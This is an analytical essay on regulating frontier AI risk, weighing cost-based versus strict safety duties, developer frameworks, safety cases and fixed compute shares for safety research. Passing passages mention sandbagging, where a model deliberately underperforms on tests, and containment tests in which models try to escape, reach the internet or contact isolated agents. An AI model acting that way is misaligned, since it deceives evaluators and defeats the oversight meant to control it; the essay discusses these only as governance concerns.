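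New York nearly went further. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. US product safety law uses similar wording, and regulators applying it weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it. The final text, completed in March 2026, replaced the ban with duties much like California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

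The same distinction helps in reading other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315. A duty to publish a plan, report incidents or hire an auditor gives outsiders information. Only a duty to keep risk below some level, or to install a particular safeguard, overrides a developer's judgment that the safeguard is too expensive.

| Text | May an organisation refuse a mitigation because of cost? | What it regulates |
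|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Yes, after considering other reasons | Nothing (voluntary advice) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if its own criteria allow it | How a certified company makes decisions |
| NIST framework | Yes, unless it considers the risk unacceptable | Nothing (voluntary advice) |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Probably not, if the mitigation is feasible and reasonable | Outcomes |
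| EU code of practice | Not if the risk would remain unacceptable | Outcomes, by criteria the developer proposes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, unless its own framework requires the mitigation | Disclosure, and whether developers follow their frameworks |

None of these texts tells a developer how much to spend.

A company often addresses the EU and California rules in the same document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's, and draws on standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

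ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. SB 53 alone does not forbid those priorities, so a case under it would need something more specific, such as a broken commitment, a misleading statement or an incident that the company failed to report.

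### Thresholds without a cost term

Developers' own frameworks often contain stricter rules than the laws that require them. Many use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

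A model reaches the High level for biology, for instance, if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must then protect the model's weights to a set standard and install safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At the Critical level, a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process itself. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

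Neither rule mentions cost. If the developer in the example had a similar framework, and only measure B met the required security standard, it would have to adopt B as soon as its model crossed the threshold. It would have to do so whether B cost $4 million or $400 million, and whichever expert was right about the chance of theft. The managers would need to know only what the model can do, which testers can at least partly assess.

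This makes the rule easy to apply, but it leaves out relevant information. It requires the same protection for two equally capable models, even if spies are trying to steal one and nobody wants the other. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect conditions outside the model, such as who might attack. Unless a threshold is linked to a specific way the harm could happen, they argue, it is harder to justify a mitigation or decide how strong it should be.

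OpenAI's daily monitoring also uses a rule that doesn't consider cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated systems flag possible breaches of critical security boundaries during training. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the affected work. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to pause, whereas in the example it lets the managers postpone measure B.

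### How cost returns

A developer can leave cost out of a rule and still consider it when deciding where the rule applies. OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, including that the company can measure the relevant capability. Risks that fail a criterion may go into a research category with looser responses. One such risk is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. OpenAI suggests finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a high estimate of the model's true ability. But other risks can fall outside the strictest rules because they are hard to measure.

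The framework's main test is also vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but no number defines "sufficiently". OpenAI promised stronger requirements for meeting this test in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the framework. The framework gives examples of safeguards and ways to check them, but OpenAI describes these as illustrations, not a definitive list. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk, which leaves room to favour a cheaper safeguard. The company's leaders then make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

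OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from citing competition as a general excuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

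Some developers openly consider benefits. Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta assesses benefits alongside risks, and that Anthropic weighed the two in its 2025 framework when setting its standards for release. A developer that does this doesn't need an exception, because it can decide that a useful model justifies more risk.

Finally, a company can rewrite its rules just as following them becomes expensive. In 2025, OpenAI had no models at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework and expected to update the framework before it built one. In August 2026, when it suspected that Astra had reached that level in cyberattacks, it was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the stronger safeguards the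 model needed.

The rule did affect OpenAI's research. Help Net Security reports that the tighter standards caused significant costs and delays. But some work on Astra continued, because training and tests that met the new standards were still allowed. OpenAI was also deciding which safeguards were adequate while it had a valuable model waiting for release.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

A threshold determines when a developer must act, but not whether its safeguards are good enough. To judge the safeguards, some industries use a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators, for example, must identify the hazards at a site and show that they have reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable. According to Behrens and Özcan, the regulator reviews these cases, and operators must update them regularly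 and after significant changes.

A safety case for the developer's weights might claim that the chance of a theft causing $1 trillion of harm is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The developer would support this with evidence about each step of the theft. Even if security tests showed that attackers succeed only 1 time in 30, the highest defensible estimate would still be 1 in 300, so the case would fail. Adding measure B would lower that only to 1 in 600. The developer would need stronger protection, better evidence on the other steps, or a reviewer willing to accept a weaker claim.

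OpenAI began moving towards this approach on 28 September 2026, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which models misbehave. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. It was still working on a framework to set out the requirements.

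Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews between three stages. Models start in sealed research environments with no live internet access. After one review, employees can use them for practical work, and after a second, the company can release them to customers. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it is less sure at that point how a model will behave. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. As a model gains more access to the outside world, safety has to depend more on how the model itself behaves.

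OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. A review before each stage helps safety work get funded because it gives safety teams a deadline that matters to the rest of the company. If a model could not move to the next stage without measure B, postponing B for a year would also postpone the model for a year.

However, the company that pays for the delay also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee. In the British nuclear system, an outside regulator judges the evidence, and the law states how the operator may count cost. OpenAI's November post includes no rule for counting cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the company gives it in a close decision.

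### Gaps in risk management for frontier AI

Better reviews would still need agreed criteria, and Ziosi and colleagues found that many are missing. They listed the open problems at each stage of risk management, without proposing solutions, and sorted them into scientific disagreements, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to apply agreed methods. They note that most AI-specific standards were written for systems with narrow uses, before general-purpose models became common.

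One open problem is how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm. Capability thresholds are especially unsuitable for harms that testing the model would not reveal, such as damage to fundamental rights. Some researchers have proposed asking the public to help set the limits.

Another problem is that developers increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. Suppose each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last one on the market. Each release would look like a small change, but after ten releases the risk could reach about 2.6 times the original level. A developer could refuse measure B every year on the grounds that its new model added little risk.

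Risk managers also haven't agreed on a method for choosing between delay, restriction and extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost–benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to public goods and harms that nobody can price. They also note that the alternatives, including robust decision making, are largely untested for frontier AI. This weakens the case for writing any single method into law, though a regulator could still require developers to disclose their baselines and explain their choices.

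### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress in safety. The last principle would go well beyond the state laws. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

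A regulator's power to block models would change the developer's calculation about measure B. Suppose the next model would earn $2 billion a year in profit, and the regulator would not allow its training until the weights were better protected. Spending $400 million a year on measure B would then be profitable, even if the owners still expected to gain almost nothing from preventing a theft. A $1 million fine would barely affect the decision.

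Under the speed limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the new model let researchers work a quarter faster, a 60-day wait would lose the developer 15 days of research at the old speed, whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic's own trial uses a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants lawmakers to consider.

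Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed outside firms would carry out mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied could still be liable for harm, so they would still have a financial reason to do more than the minimum. Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough because the public could be at risk if even one company broke them.

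His outline leaves the hardest decisions to lawmakers. They would have to choose the thresholds, define a "corresponding" improvement in safety and decide whether a regulator could consider the cost of that improvement. If the law required only "reasonable" improvements, developers could make the same arguments about measure B that they can make now.

Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, while Amodei considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable. Under a ban, such a system would be illegal no matter how much its developer spent on safeguards.

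Neither approach is close to becoming law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and could pass a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

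## Whether the worst AI risks should be mitigated regardless of cost

Amodei's proposal leaves open whether a developer could ever refuse a safeguard because of its price. The argument for ruling this out, at least for the worst risks, runs as follows:

1. Some AI harms are irreversible and fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Nobody can estimate the probability of these harms well enough to weigh it against the cost of preventing them.
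3. The companies that would do the weighing profit from a low estimate.
4. Therefore, cost should not excuse a company from preventing these harms.

Each premise has serious defenders, but most of them do not draw the conclusion. The premises give good reasons to distrust a developer that calls a safeguard too expensive, though they do not show that every safeguard is worth its cost. Showing that would require a rule for choosing when nobody knows the odds, and the rule usually proposed is the precautionary principle.

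### What the precautionary principle requires

The precautionary principle holds that governments should not wait for scientific proof before acting against a serious threat. Its best-known wording comes from the Rio Declaration, which a UN conference on the environment adopted in 1992. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, traces how the principle spread from environmental protection to public health and argues that it now obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. It cites *Artegodan*, a ruling on medicines in which an EU court put safety before economic interests.

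The Rio wording, however, covers only "cost-effective measures". Other versions have similar limits. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a precautionary principle that calls only for fairly cheap measures for AI systems that may be able to suffer. Barrett and colleagues wanted companies to act on catastrophic risks they could not measure, but aimed to leave out guidance that would impose "unreasonable cost burdens".

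The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a stronger version, which Sunstein examines in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a gunshot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can put odds on the outcomes, the sensible choice is the $50 option, because its worst outcome is much less bad. This way of choosing is called maximin. Gardiner thinks it applies when three conditions hold, which he took from the philosopher John Rawls:

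- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about what caution would cost;
- the risky option could end in a disaster that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Measure B nearly meets all these conditions, since it costs 0.4% of the developer's value a year and the theft could do $1 trillion of harm. But one of the conditions is caring little about what caution would cost, so the principle still depends on cost. It would support making the developer buy measure B, but not a measure that cost a hundred times as much.

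### Irreversible harm to people who never agreed to it

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* contrasts AI with climate change, which leaves some room for trial and error. If people lost control of an AI system more intelligent than themselves, they might never regain control. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning and add that companies may collect the rewards of AI and leave society to deal with the consequences.

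The point about consent is just as strong. A construction worker can ask for higher pay for doing a dangerous job, but patients in a hospital that hackers shut down with a stolen model never had that choice. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing those risks.

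Holding back a technology can also do irreversible harm to people who never consented. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives over ten years, but with a 0.001% chance that trials missed a serious danger to the millions who would take it. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would reject the drug.

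The same could happen with AI. Suppose a safety duty delayed the developer's next model by six months, and hospitals could have used that model to save 10,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to 5,000 deaths. If the theft would kill 100,000 people, measure B would take ten years to prevent that many expected deaths, even at the highest estimate of the risk.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the benefits of AI do not justify putting off regulation when the harm could be catastrophic. This is convincing for human extinction, which would also end the benefits, but less convincing for the theft, where the lives at stake on each side are comparable. However, this objection applies only to safeguards that delay or block something useful. Patients lose nothing if the developer can strengthen its security while it trains the model.

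Safeguards can also create new dangers. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risk, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid them all, including doing nothing. Measure B, for example, might keep out independent researchers who would have found a dangerous flaw in the model.

*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) argues more broadly that a lapse in protection is bound to happen over a long enough period, and that even a small one can do enormous damage as AI systems grow more powerful. Safety work that encourages faster development could therefore make the eventual disaster worse. The article exempts ordinary mitigation that does not have this effect, which probably includes Measure B, since it takes engineers away from building new models. A duty to mitigate risks should still let a developer refuse a safeguard that would increase the total risk,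 as the EU's rule for medical devices does.

### Odds too uncertain to weigh against the price

Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%. Phillips-Robins thinks policymakers cannot avoid the question, because every policy, including doing nothing, implies an assumption about the odds. A developer that says measure B would cost society more than it saves is assuming that the chance of theft is below 1 in 1,250 a year. On this view, the developer would do better to state its estimate and try to improve it.

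Sunstein answers this kind of argument by pointing out that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that this does not mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. The bet on measure B likewise does not reveal how many thieves there are, but it is still useful because it shows what the developer would have to believe to justify its refusal.

The premise's bigger weakness is that it treats uncertainty as all or nothing. The experts disagree about the chance of theft, but only within limits, a situation Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Those limits would be enough to decide on a very cheap or very expensive safeguard, but not on measure B. The premise can therefore be true of one safeguard and false of another that addresses the same risk.

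Spending on a danger that nobody can measure may also leave less money for reducing measurable ones. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten or more possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser but still very serious hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends whatever is necessary to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for a hazard that is almost certain to happen. A developer with a fixed safety budget would have the same problem if complying with a rule about theft used up the money for biological safeguards.

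The safety budget does not have to be fixed, though. A legal duty can make the developer spend money on safety that would otherwise go to dividends or new products, which is partly the purpose of such a duty. Skilled people are harder to find than money. If only 50 engineers know the developer's systems well enough to secure them, a rule that puts all 50 to work securing the model weights leaves none of them to watch for misuse, however rich the company is.

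### Companies that profit from a low estimate

Saeri and colleagues call the gap between those who can reduce AI risks and those exposed to them a form of moral hazard. Behrens and Özcan point out that AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it.

The companies' answers have differed. Behrens and Özcan compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's late-2024 frameworks using a hypothetical model that could help a science student make a pathogen. Anthropic had committed to stop developing such a model, while OpenAI had committed only to not releasing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. In that framework, the developer promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, terms the evaluation called vague and discretionary.

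The developer would still have a financial interest in the decision even if cost were excluded from it. If a duty applied only to catastrophic risks, classifying the theft as catastrophic would cost the developer $400 million a year. A more expensive duty would give the developer more reason to call the theft a loss of trade secrets instead, or to skip a test that might show how dangerous the model was.

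Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting outsiders classify risks using facts they can check, such as test results, the computing power used in training and how many people can access the weights. Bengio and colleagues say regulators should require developers to give external auditors extensive access from the start of a model's development. Auditors can make mistakes, but unlike the developer, they would not save $400 million by classifying the theft as a minor risk.

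A careful developer might also lose ground to a careless one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats this as a reason to make safety measures compulsory, because only a shared rule can slow everyone down together. This is a good answer where one law covers all the competitors, but a weaker one across borders. Suppose an expensive duty drove the developer out of business, and a foreign rival then built the model the developer had planned. If the yearly chance of theft was 1 in 50 at the rival and 1 in 200 at the developer with measure B, the duty would have quadrupled the risk. A duty to buy measure B is unlikely to drive a company worth $100 billion out of business, but a much more expensive duty could.

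### The stopping problem

Suppose the developer has adopted measure B, which removes half of the original risk of theft. Measure C would move all the developer's computing to guarded underground sites. It would cost $40 billion a year and remove another 1% of the original risk.

At the highest estimate, a 1 in 100 chance of theft, the original expected harm is $10 billion a year, so measure C saves $100 million a year but costs 400 times that. At the lowest estimate, it saves only $100,000 a year. A literal duty to mitigate regardless of cost would still require measure C.

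Uncertainty about thieves makes measure B hard to judge, but it does not change this result for measure C. Even if a theft were certain to happen every year without protection, measure C would prevent only $10 billion of harm a year, a quarter of its cost.

The duty would not end with measure C either, because 49% of the original risk would remain. If each further percentage point also cost $40 billion to remove, removing the rest would cost almost $2 trillion a year, about twice the harm the theft would do.

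Phillips-Robins reports the common complaint that the precautionary principle "does not know when to stop". The principle also helps little in deciding where to start. An official who wants to rule out the worst possible pandemic will find that no policy does so, and the principle gives no basis for choosing which of many partial measures to fund.

One proposed solution is to apply the principle only to threats above some level of probability. Phillips-Robins objects that this requires the probability estimates the principle was supposed to avoid. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* similarly argues that nobody can apply such a threshold with confidence if they cannot tell which side of it a case falls on. If the threshold for theft were 1 in 5,000 a year, two of the four equally credible experts would put the risk above it and two below.

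Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that ALARP eases the problem of risks that look infinitely severe. ALARP would rule out measure C, because even with a disproportion factor of 10 and the highest estimate of the risk, it would require the developer to spend at most $1 billion on a measure with that effect.

A developer worth $100 billion could not pay for measure C for even three years, so a literal duty would amount to banning the company from keeping the weights. Behrens and Özcan point out that only a complete ban on advanced AI would reduce its risk to zero, and that a ban would also remove its benefits. Lawmakers may have good reasons to ban something, but they should do so openly rather than through a rule on safeguards.

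### Four duties with a stopping point

A law can be much stricter than ordinary cost–benefit analysis without requiring measure C. Four kinds of duty would do this, and they differ mainly in what someone has to measure.

Under **a tolerability limit with ALARP below it**, the developer may not keep the weights while the chance of theft is above the limit, however much it would cost to reduce it. The developer never has to buy measure C, because it can give up the activity if meeting the limit is too expensive. Ziosi and colleagues note that the British nuclear industry has a limit of this kind. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends ways to set such thresholds for AI.

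Nobody can check directly whether an unknown probability is below a limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone steals a model's weights and uses them to do $1 trillion of harm. A cautious regulator might assume that a capable group tries to steal the weights once a year and that a successful thief has a 1 in 10 chance of doing that much harm. Each attempt must then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to fail about 3,000 times in a row. At one serious attempt a week, that would take almost 58 years, and actual thieves might be more skilled than the testers. In practice, the regulator would have to turn the limit into something it could inspect, such as a list of required safeguards.

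Under a **duty to use the best available technique**, the developer must match the best protection in practical use. Testers can find out which safeguards stop more attacks by trying the same attacks on each, so the regulator does not need to know the chance of theft. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues suggest that regulators use the best commitments any company has made to help set standards for all companies. For example, once Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, a regulator can ask why other developers have not.

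This duty does not require measure C unless some developer shows that it is practical. Cost still affects what counts as "available", which EU law on industrial pollution defines partly by whether an industry can afford a technique. The duty also works badly if the whole industry is careless, since the best protection in use may still be poor.

**A reversed burden of proof** requires the developer to adopt a safeguard unless it can prove that the safeguard is not worth its cost. The developer could not prove this for measure B, because it cannot rule out the higher estimates, but it could prove it for measure C with one line of arithmetic. The rule gives a clear answer in both cases, even if people disagree about the probability.

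Bengio and colleagues also want developers to carry the burden of proof, though they would require a developer to show that its risks are within limits set by the government. They want large safety margins because tests can miss a dangerous ability.

A reversed burden of proof can fail in two ways. First, developers may produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", documents that only rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not just because they passed a test at the end. Second, the burden is open to Pascal's mugging, since critics can keep inventing worse disasters until no developer can meet it. To guard against this, Phillips-Robins suggests that any calculation that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss should also come with a plausible case in words.

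**A ban until the developer shows that the risk is acceptable.** Bengio and colleagues say governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems, and to halt it until adequate protections are ready. This requires the same evidence as a tolerability limit, but the developer must produce it before work starts, so mistakes are more expensive. If the developer's model would benefit society by $5 billion a year, banning it is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 1 in 200 a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the ban would sacrifice $5 billion a year to avoid $10 million a year in expected harm.

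| Duty | What someone must measure | Measure B ($400 million) | Measure C ($40 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerability limit, then ALARP | The total risk, or something that stands in for it | Compulsory on most estimates | Never compulsory, since the developer can stop |
| Best available technique | Which safeguards work best | Compulsory once it is established practice | Not compulsory unless it proves practical |
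| Reversed burden of proof | The highest benefit that the evidence allows | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Ban until the risk is acceptable | The total risk, before work starts | Probably needed for approval, but may not be enough | Not compulsory, but the ban may stay in place |

The best approach to the theft is probably to combine a duty to use the best available technique with a reversed burden of proof for anything beyond it. Neither requires a reliable estimate of the total risk. A ban makes more sense for a system that could escape human control altogether, because later correction might be impossible.

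The think tank AEI (2024) rejects general precautionary rules for models such as those behind ChatGPT and prefers case-based rules for particular applications. Such rules could work well for a medical chatbot, whose errors affect identifiable patients, but they would not cover theft of model weights, which can do harm however the developer's customers use the model.

### Whether a rating should trigger a duty

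All four duties need a trigger, and a red cell in a risk matrix would be a convenient but inadequate one. A rating expresses someone's judgment of a risk, but a legal standard must specify what follows from that judgment. If a red rating made mitigation compulsory, the developer could save $400 million a year by choosing the expert whose estimate makes the theft green. If the theft were red, the rule would make measures B and C equally compulsory.

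Expert surveys would be no better as a trigger. Saeri and colleagues use a 10% chance of catastrophe to compare risks, but say this is not an objective threshold and that small changes to their severity scale could move some risks across it. Bengio and colleagues prefer government rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, which are much like the thresholds in developers' own frameworks.

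A rating alone should therefore not force a company to spend money. But a high severity rating, which does not depend on the disputed likelihood, can reasonably trigger a duty to investigate and explain. The developer would have to report the risk to the regulator, let outsiders examine its security, and justify in writing any refusal to buy measure B.

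## Fixed shares for safety and how to divide the budget

A duty to use the best available protection determines which safeguards the developer must buy, but not how much it should spend on safety in total. One way to set the total without agreeing on any probability is to make it a fixed share of a measurable quantity, such as the developer's research budget or computing power.

The managers in the example know what the company spent on research last year, even though they could argue for years about whether the chance of theft is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. If a law set the same share for every developer, none would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying. Safety teams would also no longer have to compete for money each year against projects that can show a return.

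### A third of research budgets, or a quarter of computing power

In an article circulated in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to what these organisations spend on making AI more capable. The money would go to unsolved research problems, such as detecting when a capable model gives false but convincing answers, understanding what happens inside a model, and testing models for dangerous abilities.

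They argued that more computing power alone would not solve these problems and that few researchers were working on them, since only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They also thought that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend more, but not reasons to choose a third over a fifth or a half. The figure is based on a judgment that safety deserves about as much effort as capability.

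The share might not pay for measure B either, because protecting model weights is mostly security engineering, not research. A developer could spend a third of its research budget on safety and still leave its weights poorly guarded. Bengio and colleagues treated security separately, as something governments should be ready to require.

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, made a more detailed proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). One of its options would require American developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check the split. Developers would also have to agree not to train on customers' data, since otherwise they could use the customer share to advance their own research.

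The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities. It would raise the share to perhaps 25% once the rules seemed to work.

AI Futures Project points out that its proposed constant share slows development most while AI is still fairly weak, but the group thinks extra time is worth more later, when AI is more dangerous and can help with safety research. It would prefer a limit on each company's total risk, judged by outside assessors, if a government could run such a system competently.

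### What became of OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). A new Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever would do the core research, and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

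Within a year, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew reports that the *New Yorker* later found the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

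The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The words "secured to date" also tied the amount to the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

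In the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five senators' first question was whether the company still planned to honour the commitment. OpenAI answered that it would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman then described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

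Altman's version is easier to meet because, if the 20% covers safety efforts of every kind, OpenAI can count its existing work on problems such as misuse, bias and overreliance. The 2023 announcement described the new team's work as additional to those efforts. OpenAI had promised the computing power for one particular problem, although it could fairly say that it had always expected many teams to take part.

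Outsiders can check a fixed share for safety only if its terms specify the total it is a share of, the period it covers, what work counts as safety, and who may use the money or chips.

### A model of three uses for computing power

Gan's model of how a developer divides its computing power can also be used to compare safety shares, once someone supplies estimates of risk. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. In the baseline, the developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The period then lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

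Danger builds up in two ways. Some of it comes with every month that a capable model is in use. The rest comes with every advance in capability, whether the advance is fast or slow. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both by the same proportion:

danger at a given moment = (danger from models in use + danger from advancing) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Adding 0.69 to the stock of knowledge halves all later danger. The model sums the danger over the whole period and converts the total, H, into a probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H). In the baseline, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Halving H would lower it to 50%.

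Extra safety research has diminishing returns. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power and comes, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by half.

Gan imagines a regulator that lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. Customers' benefits also have diminishing returns, so within this limit the regulator can cut their share from 45% to 35.2% and raise the safety share to 14.8%. The regulator can also vary the shares over time while keeping customers' total loss the same.

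| Plan | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point in capability | 51.0% |

None of these plans delays any new capability, because the extra computing power comes entirely from customers. If the baseline chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the plan removes about half of the total danger.

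### Why early spending does more

Moving from a constant share to the twelve-stage plan lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost seven percentage points at no extra cost. Knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, and three quarters of the baseline danger arises in the second half of capability development. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then.

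This conflicts with AI Futures Project's view that time is most valuable late in the process. The disagreement is largely about how much AI will help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, a given safety share produces knowledge at the same rate throughout. If safety research instead became steadily more productive as models improved, raising safety's share relative to customers' over time could make sense only if that productivity more than tripled over the period.

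The model also assumes that safety progress depends on the share of computing power spent on safety, not the amount. A developer that doubled its chips and kept spending 10% of them on safety would learn no faster than before. If more chips did speed up safety research, waiting for them would have some advantage, and the case for spending early would be weaker.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

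Computing power taken from capability research does more for safety than the same amount taken from customers, because slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At the 14.8% safety share, a further unit taken from research reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

But taking computing power from research also delays the finished AI, by about three days for each percentage point moved. How much this delay hurts customers depends on how many of the research computers they can use when capability research ends. If they can use all of them immediately, their share jumps to 95%, so they lose a lot with every month of delay, and it is better to take the computing power from them during the 18 months. If they can't use any, the delay only means they get better models later, and capability research should also give up some of its share. In the baseline, the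 dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after research ends.

Gan finds that the answer depends on the size of the sacrifice. If customers can lose more than about 30% of the value of their services, taking further computing power for safety from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even when customers could use every freed computer. This is because customers have so little left by then that each further cut hurts them badly.

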